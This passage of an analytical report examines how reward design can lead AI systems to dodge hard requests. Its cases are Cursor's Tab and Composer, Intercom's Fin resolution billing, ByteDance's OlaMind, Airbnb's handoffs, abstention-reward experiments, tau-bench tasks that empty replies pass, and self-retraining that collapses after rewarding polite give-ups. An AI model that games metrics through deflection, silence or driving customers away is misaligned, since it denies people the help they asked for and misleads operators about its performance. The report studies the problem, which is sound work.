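Cursor published a report on Tab, its edit-suggestion feature, in September 2025. Training made Tab suggest edits less often, which resembles the drop in Composer's editing rate, but Cursor designed Tab's reward to have this effect.

Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. In almost all of these cases, the programmer hasn't asked for anything. A wrong suggestion interrupts them, while a missing one leaves them a little more to type. Composer's users, however, have asked for an edit, and they still need it if the model avoids making one.

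The incentive to stay silent was also limited, because Tab's 25% threshold doesn't rise as the model makes fewer suggestions. Jackson and colleagues add that the real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. If the reward had ignored size, Tab could have kept its acceptance rate high by offering only trivial completions, the problem GitHub noticed in Copilot.

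For Tab, Cursor published both the fall in suggestions and the rise in acceptance. If it also published the share of requests in which Composer edited code and the share of those edits that lasted, readers could judge much better whether Composer's gains came from better edits or fewer risky ones.

### What Intercom counts as a resolution

In customer service, models can dodge hard requests in a different way. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each resolution by its support agent, Fin, whether confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says that Fin's last answer helped, and assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for anything more.

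Fin has to give an answer to earn a resolution. Replies to greetings and unanswered clarifying questions don't count, so Fin can't avoid hard requests by asking clarifying questions, as Composer did. Its avoidance would have to look like an answer, such as a summary of the refund policy sent to a customer who wants to know why one charge is wrong. If the customer gives up after reading it, the conversation counts as resolved.

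A business can set Fin to collect details before it brings in a member of staff. If a customer asks for a person and then doesn't reply when Fin asks for more information, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges the business for it. Some of those customers will have found the answer themselves, and others will have lost patience.

Intercom's deduction for customers who return to the same conversation applies even in a later billing period, but not if the customer telephones or starts a new chat three days later. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026), who was considering building a product to check for such returns, asked other Intercom users how often they happen. Nobody who replied had measured this. One user, whose company handles about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found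 only a handful where the customer was still struggling. Some of those customers had come back through another channel and immediately asked for a person. The auditor thought Fin's first answer had nearly always been good. Another user had occasionally seen Fin "resolve" a conversation while the customer was clearly struggling, and blamed the configuration. These are anecdotes, but they don't suggest that false resolutions were common at either company.

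### Which outcomes trained Fin?

Intercom has said that it trained Fin's models on resolution outcomes, but not exactly which outcomes. Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, gave the most detailed account on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026. He said his team had built a "resolution model" (a reward model, in this report's terms) to predict whether an answer would resolve a customer's question, and had used its predictions in reinforcement learning. Other parts of the reward covered features such as answer length and the use of bullet points, and separate language models acted as judges. Reid didn't specify whether the resolution model learned only from confirmed resolutions or also from assumed ones.

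A reward model trained to count a customer's silent departure as a success, as well as a customer's confirmation, could learn to favour answers that make people give up. One trained only on confirmations would be much less likely to learn this, but it could still favour features of replies to easily satisfied customers.

The timing of Reid's interview adds to the uncertainty, because Fin still used Anthropic's Claude models then for its hardest job, writing the answer. Intercom announced its own model for that job, Apex 1.0, in March and credited it to billions of data points from human and automated support. Neither the announcement nor VentureBeat's report explains which outcomes counted as successes, or whether a conversation still counted as a success in the training data after the customer reopened it. The deduction for reopened conversations is a billing rule, which Intercom may or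 may not apply in training.

Intercom has been clearer about how it trains the models that find and rank help articles for Fin. The company announced on the Fin website that these models would learn from successful conversations, and Reid confirmed that the retrieval model trains directly on customers' statements that an answer helped. An article used mostly to answer easy questions will collect many such statements, so the training has to separate how useful the article is from how easy the questions are.

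Reid's team trained a candidate model offline, then compared it with the current model on real customers before release, whereas Cursor trained on live conversations in a continuous loop. Reid described a check against a "deflection machine", where deflection means a customer leaves without reaching a human. Under this check, assumed resolutions should rise, confirmed resolutions shouldn't fall, and their ratio should stay roughly constant. He estimated that confirmed resolutions occur at about 30% to 40% of the rate of assumed ones.

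This check would catch the simplest kind of avoidance, but gains on easy requests could hide it. Suppose the current model produces 400 assumed resolutions and 140 confirmed ones, a ratio of 35%. If a candidate model drove 40 more people with billing disputes to give up, it would have 440 and 140, or about 32%, and Intercom would notice. But if the candidate also earned 14 new confirmations from people with forgotten passwords whom the current model had failed, the ratio would return to 35%. The candidate would pass even though it served people with billing disputes worse than the current model does.

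### Can resolutions rise without better answers?

*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes an experiment in which Intercom delayed some of Fin's replies. It randomly assigned 90% of conversations to the normal speed and split the rest between added delays of 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. The delay didn't change how Fin produced its answers, yet the resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, which the team had expected because more people leave when they have to wait. Two follow-up experiments gave similar results.

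Surprisingly, confirmed resolutions also seemed to rise, by 0.4 points at the longer delays, with no increase in negative feedback. Tabacof's best explanation is that people value a reply more when it seems to have taken effort. So even an explicit "that helped" depends partly on the wait. Delay can also distort training, since longer answers take longer to produce and may appear to resolve more questions because of the wait.

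Intercom continued to make Fin faster rather than exploit the finding. By March 2025, the median wait for the first words of a reply was 7 seconds, 60% below its peak. Intercom also began correcting its other experiments for differences in speed. But people made that choice, and nothing in a training process that scored only resolutions would have favored it.

This affects what we can conclude from Apex's results. According to VentureBeat, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Intercom also reported that one large gaming company's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. A change that fast can't come from badly served customers slowly drifting away, so the model's behaviour must have mattered. But if these overall resolution rates follow Intercom's usual definition, some of the gain could come from people who left without a usable answer. Apex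 1.0 was also faster than its rivals. On Tabacof's evidence, that should have lowered its rate slightly, so the comparison may understate the improvement in its answers.

According to the Fin product page, Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Confirmed resolutions are a better measure because the customer has to respond, so customers who leave silently can't account for the increase in them. This is evidence that more people were satisfied with what they got.

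The figure doesn't show who those people were. Suppose Apex 1.0 earned 200 confirmations, 170 from people with forgotten passwords and 30 from people with disputed bills. If Apex 2.0 earned 202 from the first group and 15 from the second, the total would rise by 8.5% while confirmations from people with disputed bills halved. The product page doesn't break the figure down by difficulty or report assumed resolutions, transfers to humans or returning customers alongside it. A fall in hallucinations is also ambiguous, because a model can make fewer false statements by answering fewer difficult questions. Intercom promotes Apex as "knowing when not to answer", which is good if the customer then reaches somebody who can answer.

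Intercom's definition of a resolution therefore permits drift toward easy cases. Nothing in its published results shows that drift occurred.

### Better service, or harder access to a person?

Support companies often report both that more problems were resolved and that fewer customers were passed to human staff. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, report both results for OlaMind, a system that ByteDance tested in two of its own support services. They randomly assigned users to OlaMind or the existing assistant. For questions about ByteDance's online community, the share of sessions that users marked as resolved rose by 28.92%, and the share passed to a human fell by 6.08%. For livestreaming, the first share rose by 18.42% and the second fell by 7.12%. Conversations also became more than 20% shorter.

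These results are stronger evidence than a rise in closed tickets. Users had to mark the session as resolved, so silence didn't count as success, and random assignment makes an easier mix of users an unlikely explanation. The training reward came from language models, not customers. They graded each reply for quality, compliance with company policy and correct use of tools, and later for business risk and hallucination. OlaMind therefore couldn't learn directly that impatient customers lower its score.

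Judges can still reward a model for not attempting what the user asked. Gao and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "Can you help unban my account?" Under the scoring guide, the ideal reply only directs the user to pick a penalty record from a list. A reply loses points for wording such as "help unban", because the assistant mustn't stray from that step. The step may be a sensible first one, since the assistant has to know which penalty the user means. But here the company, not the training process, decided how little the assistant should attempt.

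The results by type of question show why the two headline figures aren't enough. For one type of identity and compliance question, resolutions rose by 69.19% and transfers fell by 22.49%, which fits a large improvement. For one type of question about the platform's social features, transfers fell by 26.32% but resolutions rose by only 8.18%. What this means depends on the starting rates, which Gao and colleagues don't give. If the percentages are relative changes, two invented starting points lead to opposite conclusions:

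| Per 1,000 sessions | Resolved before | Resolved after | Transferred before | Transferred after | Neither, before | Neither, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few transfers at first | 600 | 649 | 100 | 74 | 300 | 277 |
| Many transfers at first | 400 | 433 | 300 | 221 | 300 | 346 |

In the first row, resolutions rise by more than transfers fall. In the second, 46 more users per 1,000 end up with neither a resolution nor a transfer to a person. Some of them may have got what they needed without marking the request as resolved, and others may have been unable to reach a person.

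Tone could also affect both measures. Gao and colleagues trained OlaMind to sound human, and evaluators mistook the final version for a person 60.5% of the time, up from 47.5% for an earlier version. Someone who thinks they are already talking to a person has less reason to ask for one. More people might also mark a session as resolved if the assistant is friendlier. Either effect could improve the results without improving the help users get, though it wouldn't mean that OlaMind avoids hard questions.

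To distinguish better service from harder access to a human, a company would have to report both whether customers wrote again and what happened to those who wanted a human. Airbnb has published part of this in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new support assistant that uses one model to make decisions and another to write replies. In a randomised test with about 2,700 users, the share of replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share that transferred a user who had asked for a human fell from 5.60% to 3.08%.

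Despite these falls, the proportion of users who actually reached a human hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The falls alone would suggest that the assistant had started withholding transfers, but Zhao and colleagues take the steady proportion as evidence that it hadn't. This makes a large loss of access unlikely, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of users got through, and they give no margin of error for the change. In the same test, the proportion of users who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 points, but the result was also compatible with a small fall.

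The team also ran old requests through both assistants to compare how they handled the same cases. The new assistant still transferred nearly all the requests that the old one had transferred to a human. It was more cautious about displaying the booking or listing that the user seemed to mean. The old assistant often displayed one and was usually wrong. Only 8.3% of the bookings it displayed were correct, compared with 89.1% for the new assistant, but the new assistant missed more of the bookings it should have shown.

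Zhao and colleagues examined 6,945 turns where the old assistant had displayed something and the new one displayed nothing. The new assistant still gave a correct answer in 47.75% of them, asked a question in 1.43%, and offered or arranged a transfer in 3.87%. In the remaining 47%, its answer wasn't fully correct. They call this a known weakness, and they could measure it only because they had kept the turns where the new assistant displayed nothing.

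## How should a refusal, a question or a handoff be scored?

An operator who keeps deflections in the training data has to score each one. The right score depends on how likely the model was to succeed and on what happens to the user if it doesn't try.

### How likely must success be?

The 25% threshold for Cursor's Tab assumed that a deflection scores 0. Suppose it scores $d$ instead, while a success earns $G$ and a failure costs $L$. With a chance of success $p$, an attempt earns $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, so a model that maximises its reward attempts the request when this is more than $d$, which means

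$$p > \frac{L+d}{G+L}$$

With $G = L = 1$, lowering $d$ from 0 to −0.6 moves the threshold from 50% to 20%, so the model would now attempt a disputed bill that it has a 30% chance of settling.

The formula also implies that $d$ should lie strictly between $-L$ and $G$. If a deflection scores no better than a failure ($d \le -L$), the threshold is zero or below, and guessing never scores worse than deflecting. If a deflection scores at least as well as a success ($d \ge G$), the model gains nothing by trying.

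*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a version for handoffs in which the penalty is $c_w$ for a mistake, $c_\ell$ for using a human's time and zero for a correct decision. The threshold is $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If the penalty for a mistake is four times the penalty for asking a human, the model should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 75%. This version doesn't count mistakes by the human, so it suits handoffs to someone who reliably gets the decision right.

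### What is a handoff worth?

Many support customers have no such person waiting for them. Suppose the company's billing staff settle 90% of disputes. If their work is scored like the assistant's own attempts, it averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If we subtract 0.3 for the customer's wait and the staff's time, the handoff is worth 0.5, and the chance of success needed to justify an attempt by the assistant rises to 75%.

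If there are no billing staff, the assistant can only tell the customer that it doesn't handle disputes. The bill stays unsettled, but the customer hasn't received a wrong answer, so the operator might score this −0.6 rather than −1.

| Request | Chance of success | Value of attempting | Value of handoff to staff | Value of dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten password | 90% | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
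| Disputed bill | 30% | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The assistant should attempt the password reset at both companies. It should hand the disputed bill to staff if they are available and try to resolve it itself if they aren't. Giving every deflection the same score would favor the wrong choice at one of the two companies.

These values assume that the customer gets no further help after a failed attempt. If the customer can still reach the staff afterwards, and the wasted attempt reduces the value of that handoff by only 0.2, a failure is worth $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Attempting the dispute is then worth $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, slightly more than an immediate handoff. The assistant therefore risks less by trying when customers can easily reach a person afterwards.

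Experiments with two language models suggest that trying a task before handing it off can be cheap. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a cheaper model starts a task and a stronger, more expensive one takes over. On coding tasks, the cheaper model scored 85 alone and the stronger one 95. A late handover scored 94 at less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. But on tasks that turn data into text, a late handover scored 45.6, compared with 49.3 for an early one. Quality tended to suffer when the cheaper model had already produced part of the final output. Staff may face a similar problem when a customer has already acted on bad advice.

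The value of a question depends on what the answer would change. Suppose 80% of customers reply when the assistant asks which charge is wrong, and a reply raises the assistant's chance of settling the dispute from 30% to 70%. If silence counts as a dead end, the question is worth $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$, compared with −0.4 for attempting to settle the dispute straight away. For the customer with the forgotten password, a question that reveals nothing new is worth $0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, less than the 0.8 for sending the link.

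### What happens when developers reward abstention?

Most experiments on this use factual or mathematical questions, where a model can abstain by replying "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They also tried other scores for abstaining. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered factual questions using retrieved documents. The thresholds come from the formula above.

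| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 points, reducing errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 increased abstentions by another 9.7 points, but 6.1 of those points came from correct answers. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since the extra abstentions should now fall on questions the model had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. Whether these abstentions are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

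On a subset of questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, the model with the neutral score abstained on 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. A model trained with a score of −1 for abstaining was wrong on nearly all of them.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) keeps the score for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty for errors instead, using logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 95%, the model abstained on everything.

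The model in *REIN* (2026) also abstained more often on harder problems, replying "I don't know" to 3.2% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test and 31.8% of the hardest. This pattern could mean that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, as *REIN* concludes, or that it avoids hard problems it could solve. *TruthRL* provides stronger evidence because it also shows how many correct answers its model gave up.

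*TIAR* (2026) objects that a neutral score fixes the threshold for abstaining at a 50% chance of success, regardless of difficulty. It proposes an abstention score that falls from 1 to −1 as the estimated chance of success rises from 0% to 100%. But this score is zero at 50%, so the threshold stays the same. The proposal instead changes the size of the incentive on either side of the threshold, which may help the model learn the same rule faster.

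### Why training can miss the threshold

The formula describes a model that has finished learning, but a model can start avoiding questions before it has learned to answer them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, when a model abstains on some attempts at a question, its other attempts are often all wrong. Abstaining earns more reward than those wrong answers, so it becomes more common. Once the model abstains every time, all its responses earn the same reward, so learning stops.

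Researchers trained a Llama model on everyday factual questions. When only correct answers were rewarded, it answered 56.3% correctly and never abstained. When it scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, it answered 34.9% correctly and abstained on 53.6%, so it was giving up many answers that it could have learned to get right. To correct this, the researchers penalised abstention if any of the model's sampled answers to the question was correct and rewarded it if none was. Together with an early training stage that favoured answering, this raised correct answers to 42.7% and cut abstention to 40.6%. However, errors rose from 11.5% to 16.7%, perhaps because a single lucky guess was enough for abstention on that question to be penalised. A live service can't easily use this method because it requires several attempts at each question and an answer key.

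In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the threshold by training a small model with different penalties for errors. The model initially solved about 70% of the grade-school math problems it answered. In two runs with a threshold of about 90%, it ended up answering at most 3% of problems. It presumably also stopped answering easy problems that it had well over a 90% chance of solving. In one run with a threshold of about 75%, the model kept answering, although its initial success rate was below the threshold.

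They explain this kind of survival as a race between two effects. Attempts become rarer while they earn less than the safe option, but practice makes the remaining attempts better. The best evidence comes from logic problems on which the model could take a fixed reward or try for a larger one by supplying a valid proof. As a control, some runs rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so writing better proofs did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs, attempts initially earned less than the safe option. The model kept attempting in five of the nine runs that checked its proofs, with two undecided, and in none of the runs with random rewards.

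A model that stops attempting hard requests loses the practice that might have made them worth attempting. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for successful attempts at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder logic problems, a model trained this way kept attempting at least 67% of the time. The same model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

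The training program can also erase part of the score. Standard GRPO subtracts a baseline from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in that group of responses, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose half the responses to a question abstain and score 0, and the other half are wrong. Whether an error scores −1 or −9, the abstentions end up at +1 and the errors at −1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why earlier models ignored instructions about how sure they should be before answering. The size of the penalty affects the result only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions together, and such groups were rare in their training.

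They removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties. After these changes, raising the target accuracy in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised their model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. Wei and colleagues kept the division, and abstention still changed with the score it was given, so the division doesn't always remove the signal. But an operator can't assume that a carefully chosen value of $d$ will produce the intended threshold.

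### When doing nothing counts as success

Customer-service tests can reward avoidance by treating inaction as the right answer. In *τ-bench*, an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, were deliberately impossible. The test counted these tasks as solved if the database stayed unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

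If a developer used these scores as rewards, the model could get full marks on every impossible task without looking up the booking or reading the ticket rules. A model that couldn't tell possible tasks from impossible ones would average 0.38 by staying silent, so it would score higher by trying only if it succeeded more than 38% of the time. Better models can still gain by acting on the possible tasks, but they get no extra reward for explaining a refusal.

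A customer would notice the difference between a helpful refusal and silence. In an example from *τ-bench* (2024), a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent should refuse, then propose cancelling the flight and booking another. Giving credit only if the agent checks the booking, gives the correct reason and offers any permitted alternative would distinguish this reply from silence. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of web browsing, where an automated judge accepted empty replies to tasks with no valid answer.

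### What happens when deflection costs too much?

Heavily penalizing every refusal, question or handoff prevents this kind of avoidance but encourages guessing. In the *TruthRL* experiment, scoring abstentions as errors produced the most correct answers, but also twice as many errors as scoring them as neutral.

In software, an unnecessary edit can be the equivalent of a guess. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two coding models to judge whether short programs contained a bug. Calling a program correct earned a fixed reward, and calling it buggy earned a larger one if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Before this training, the models recognised 80% and 74% of the correct programs. Those figures fell to 45% and 52% in runs where looking for a bug in a faulty program initially earned three times as much reward as calling it correct. They hardly changed when it earned only twice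 as much. These are single runs, but they show how rewarding a model for acting can also lead it to act when it should leave things alone. Cursor faced the same risk when it changed its reward to stabilise Composer's editing rate.

In customer service, heavy penalties for handoffs can also keep people from reaching staff. Suppose the operator scores every handoff at −0.6, although billing staff are available and a handoff is really worth 0.5. An assistant that maximises its reward will try to settle all 100 disputed bills that arrive and succeed with 30. The staff would have settled 90, but the operator would see fewer handoffs in its records, which would look like an improvement.

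Stoianov and colleagues tried to avoid both errors by making the reward for a handoff depend on the conversation. Their support agent could earn credit for a handoff if the customer's latest message appeared to ask for a person, or if answering required no documents and none of the sampled responses had looked up the customer's records. Other handoffs scored zero, and an eligible handoff earned less if another sampled response had given a better answer. They also limited the agent's credit for asking questions that contained no factual claims.

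These rules discourage the agent from passing on work it could do, but they could also discourage good handoffs. An agent that looked up the account, found that it lacked the authority to help and passed the customer on would earn nothing unless the customer had asked for a person. Human reviewers found critical errors in only 0.7% of the deployed agent's conversations, so any such harm was probably rare or mild in that service. But the agent dealt only with a referral programme, where fewer requests may need special authority than in billing.

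A heavy penalty for abstaining is safer if it applies only to requests that the model should have attempted. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalises abstention only on questions that have an answer. Without the penalty, accuracy on those questions dropped sharply and false refusals rose. A penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5, and the model still did well at refusing unanswerable questions. Such a penalty is harder to apply in deployment, because the operator seldom knows which requests the model could have handled.

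### What if the model misjudges its chances?

Every threshold depends on the model's ability to distinguish a 30% chance of success from a 90% one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance accurately.

Suppose the right threshold is 75% and the model overestimates its chances of success by 20 percentage points. It will then attempt any request with a true chance above 55%. Attempting a request with a 60% chance scores 0.2 on average, while handing it off would score 0.5. If the model instead underestimates its chances by 20 points, it will hand off every request with a true chance below 95%, including requests about forgotten passwords. An operator could correct a constant error by moving the threshold, but the error usually varies.

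DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this on decisions such as whether a loan would be approved or a hotel booking cancelled. They first told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, to see when each would escalate the decision to a human. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others, which usually escalated even when they were almost certain to be right. They then withheld the accuracy figures and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was close to its actual accuracy on average, at 80% and 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some judgements about toxic comments, so no single threshold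 would correct both errors.

Applying a threshold was much easier for the model than estimating the chance of success. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to calculate the expected cost of a mistake. It made nearly every decision correctly when they supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% when they didn't and it made up a figure.

Coding agents also tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports true success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, all well below the agents' estimates. In one example, the estimate was 72% before any code existed and 78% midway through. With a threshold of 50%, such an agent would attempt many tasks that it should decline or hand off.

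Models can misjudge the hardest requests most. The smaller model that He and colleagues trained met every accuracy target on grade-school mathematics, but on a set of obscure factual questions, of which it could answer only about 5%, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points.

Live outcomes add a problem like the one with programmers who reject most suggestions, because the model learns how likely it is to be recorded as successful rather than how likely it is to help. Suppose the assistant solves 80% of one customer's problems, but the customer confirms only a quarter of the solutions. The recorded success rate is 20%, so an attempt appears to be worth −0.6, and a fixed score of 0.5 for handoffs would make the assistant hand this customer off every time. If the operator also scored handoffs by the customer's confirmations, staff who solved 90% of the problems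 would have a recorded rate of 22.5%. After deducting 0.3 for the handoff, its score would be −0.85, and the assistant would correctly keep trying.

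## What happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on its successes?

An operator can train a model on outcomes by keeping its successful attempts, training it to imitate them, and repeating the process with the new model. This method needs no score for refusals, questions or handoffs. Failing to settle a disputed bill and refusing to look at it both have no effect on training, because only successes become examples. As long as the operator judges success correctly, the model gains nothing by avoiding hard requests. But easy requests may supply most of the examples, so the model could still drift toward them.

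Such drift could involve uneven learning, forgetting or learned avoidance. With uneven learning, the model improves faster on easy requests but doesn't get worse at hard ones. With forgetting, practice on easy requests damages its ability to handle hard ones. With learned avoidance, the model could still handle hard requests but has stopped trying because other behavior scores better. A falling success rate on hard requests could come from either forgetting or avoidance. To tell which, we need a record of what the model attempted or a test in which it has to try.

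### Nightly retraining

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) repeatedly retrained two Qwen3 language models on their own work. The models have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge chose which attempts to use as training examples. Each night the training program adjusted a small set of added weights to imitate those examples and some recent ones, leaving the original model unchanged. Kongsilp measured progress with a fixed exam on tasks the model never practised. There were 127 such runs, some of them a year long.

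In 115 of the runs, the smaller model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It read a request, then searched and browsed until it bought something or reached 15 steps. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases matched the requests. The first experiment compared four judges over 14 days, with five runs per judge, though one run crashed early. The simulated shopper knew whether the purchase was right, and either stayed silent or reacted with a fixed kind of sentence for each outcome.

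| Judge | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The shopper's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own view of its attempt | 27 |
| The model's own view, after hearing the shopper | 23 |
| No judge and no training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved at first, reaching averages of 55 and 45 by day 7, and then lost most of the gain. In five year-long runs where the model judged itself after hearing the shopper, the average peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5. A year-long run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Three alternative designs for the added weights, meant to protect earlier learning, didn't stop the decline. The choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, because every run not judged by the true outcome also included second tries at rejected tasks and extra training on the successful ones.

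The model mostly learned to complete purchases in WebShop. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After 14 days of lessons chosen by the true outcome, it bought something on 99%, in three steps on average. Its purchases didn't match the requests any better than before (67 points out of 100 before training and 63 after). In the 12 runs that collapsed, the model bought something on 4% of tasks. A collapse in WebShop therefore means the model stopped completing purchases, including ones it had managed before.

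### When a thank-you counts as success

A deployed system rarely has access to the true outcome, so Kongsilp also built a separate model that infers from the user's reaction whether the attempt succeeded. This model receives the request, what the user says and what the user does next, but not the true outcome. It stays fixed throughout a run, so the shopping model can't change how it classifies attempts.

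The first version of the reader did fairly well with the plain shopper, averaging 40 on day 14. Kongsilp then tested a second version with more realistic shoppers. When the model bought nothing, a shopper typically had a 50% chance of giving up, a 30% chance of repeating the request and a 20% chance of staying silent, though a randomly chosen personality shifted these odds. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the shoppers' replies. Many shoppers were polite about failure. One who had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60 got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction its top score.

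Two of the five runs with this reader reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. The training data for each of those three that night included one to three thankful give-ups.

A few mistakes could do this much damage partly because the model had little else to learn from. In the runs with a reader, the first night's training used at most six lessons. The program also counted each step as a separate example, so a failed attempt that used all 15 steps had five times the weight of a three-step purchase. The problem then sustained itself, because a model that never buys anything gives up more often, and the reader accepts some of those give-ups. In the collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failures. Kongsilp tried counting each attempt once and training only after five new lessons, but two of five runs still collapsed.

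The first night gives the best evidence that bad lessons cause the collapse, because every run starts at about the same level. Across all three versions of the reader, 7 of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and 6 of those 7 ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. Kongsilp also found a strong negative correlation across 97 runs between the share of failures among the lessons and the final score ($\rho = -0.81$). But this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures.

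The WebShop model's behavior is close to learned avoidance, because the judge rewarded not finishing and the model stopped finishing. Intercom's definition of a resolution has a similar loophole, since it counts a customer who quietly gives up after an answer as a success. However, the WebShop model stopped buying on nearly all requests, not just hard ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model could still have completed a purchase if it had been forced to choose a product.

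The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if it isn't. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. The test wasn't independent, because the reader's labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers customer's goodbye. The new version also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%.

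Four of the five runs with this reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the runs judged by the true outcome. Too few lessons may be the cause, but runs in the earlier experiments had held their gains for 14 days on even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting runs judged by the true outcome to two lessons a day.

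### Sincere thanks for a failed task

τ²-bench extends the customer-service test τ-bench. The agent changes bookings, orders or phone plans in a database that the simulated customer never sees, whereas the WebShop shoppers knew what they had received. Kongsilp trained both sizes of model on τ²-bench for 30 days, using either the test's own check of the database or the third version of the reader as the judge. Each combination of model and judge had three runs.

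The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted. The reader had correctly identified these customers as satisfied. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and called the result perfect, even though the agent hadn't completed the task. Reading reactions more accurately wouldn't fix this, since the customer didn't know about the failure.

Some algebra shows when such a judge does harm. Suppose the model succeeds with probability $s$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures. The share of successes among the lessons is then

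$$\frac{st}{st + (1-s)f}$$

which is higher than $s$ only if $t > f$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same boundary for reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. Above it, mistakes mostly slow learning down, and below it, training makes wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced the boundary.

By this standard, the same reader was useful for retail customers and harmful for airline customers. In conversations recorded before training, it accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, but 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. If the model succeeds on 25% of airline tasks, only about 6% of the airline conversations it trains on would be successes. The reader probably accepted more airline failures because the right answer to some airline requests is a refusal, which disappoints the customer,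 while an agent that breaks the rules may get thanked. Training on these reactions would teach the model to attempt things it should decline, which is the opposite of avoidance.

The 1.7B model's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. In one run, the practice success rate fell from 17% in the first five days to below 1% in days 21 to 25, while conversations grew from about 15 agent turns to 22. The 0.6B model's airline and retail scores didn't change. Kongsilp thinks this model avoided a decline because it learned so little, but it took in 2.4 lessons a day, nearly as many as the larger model's 2.6.

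### When every lesson is correct

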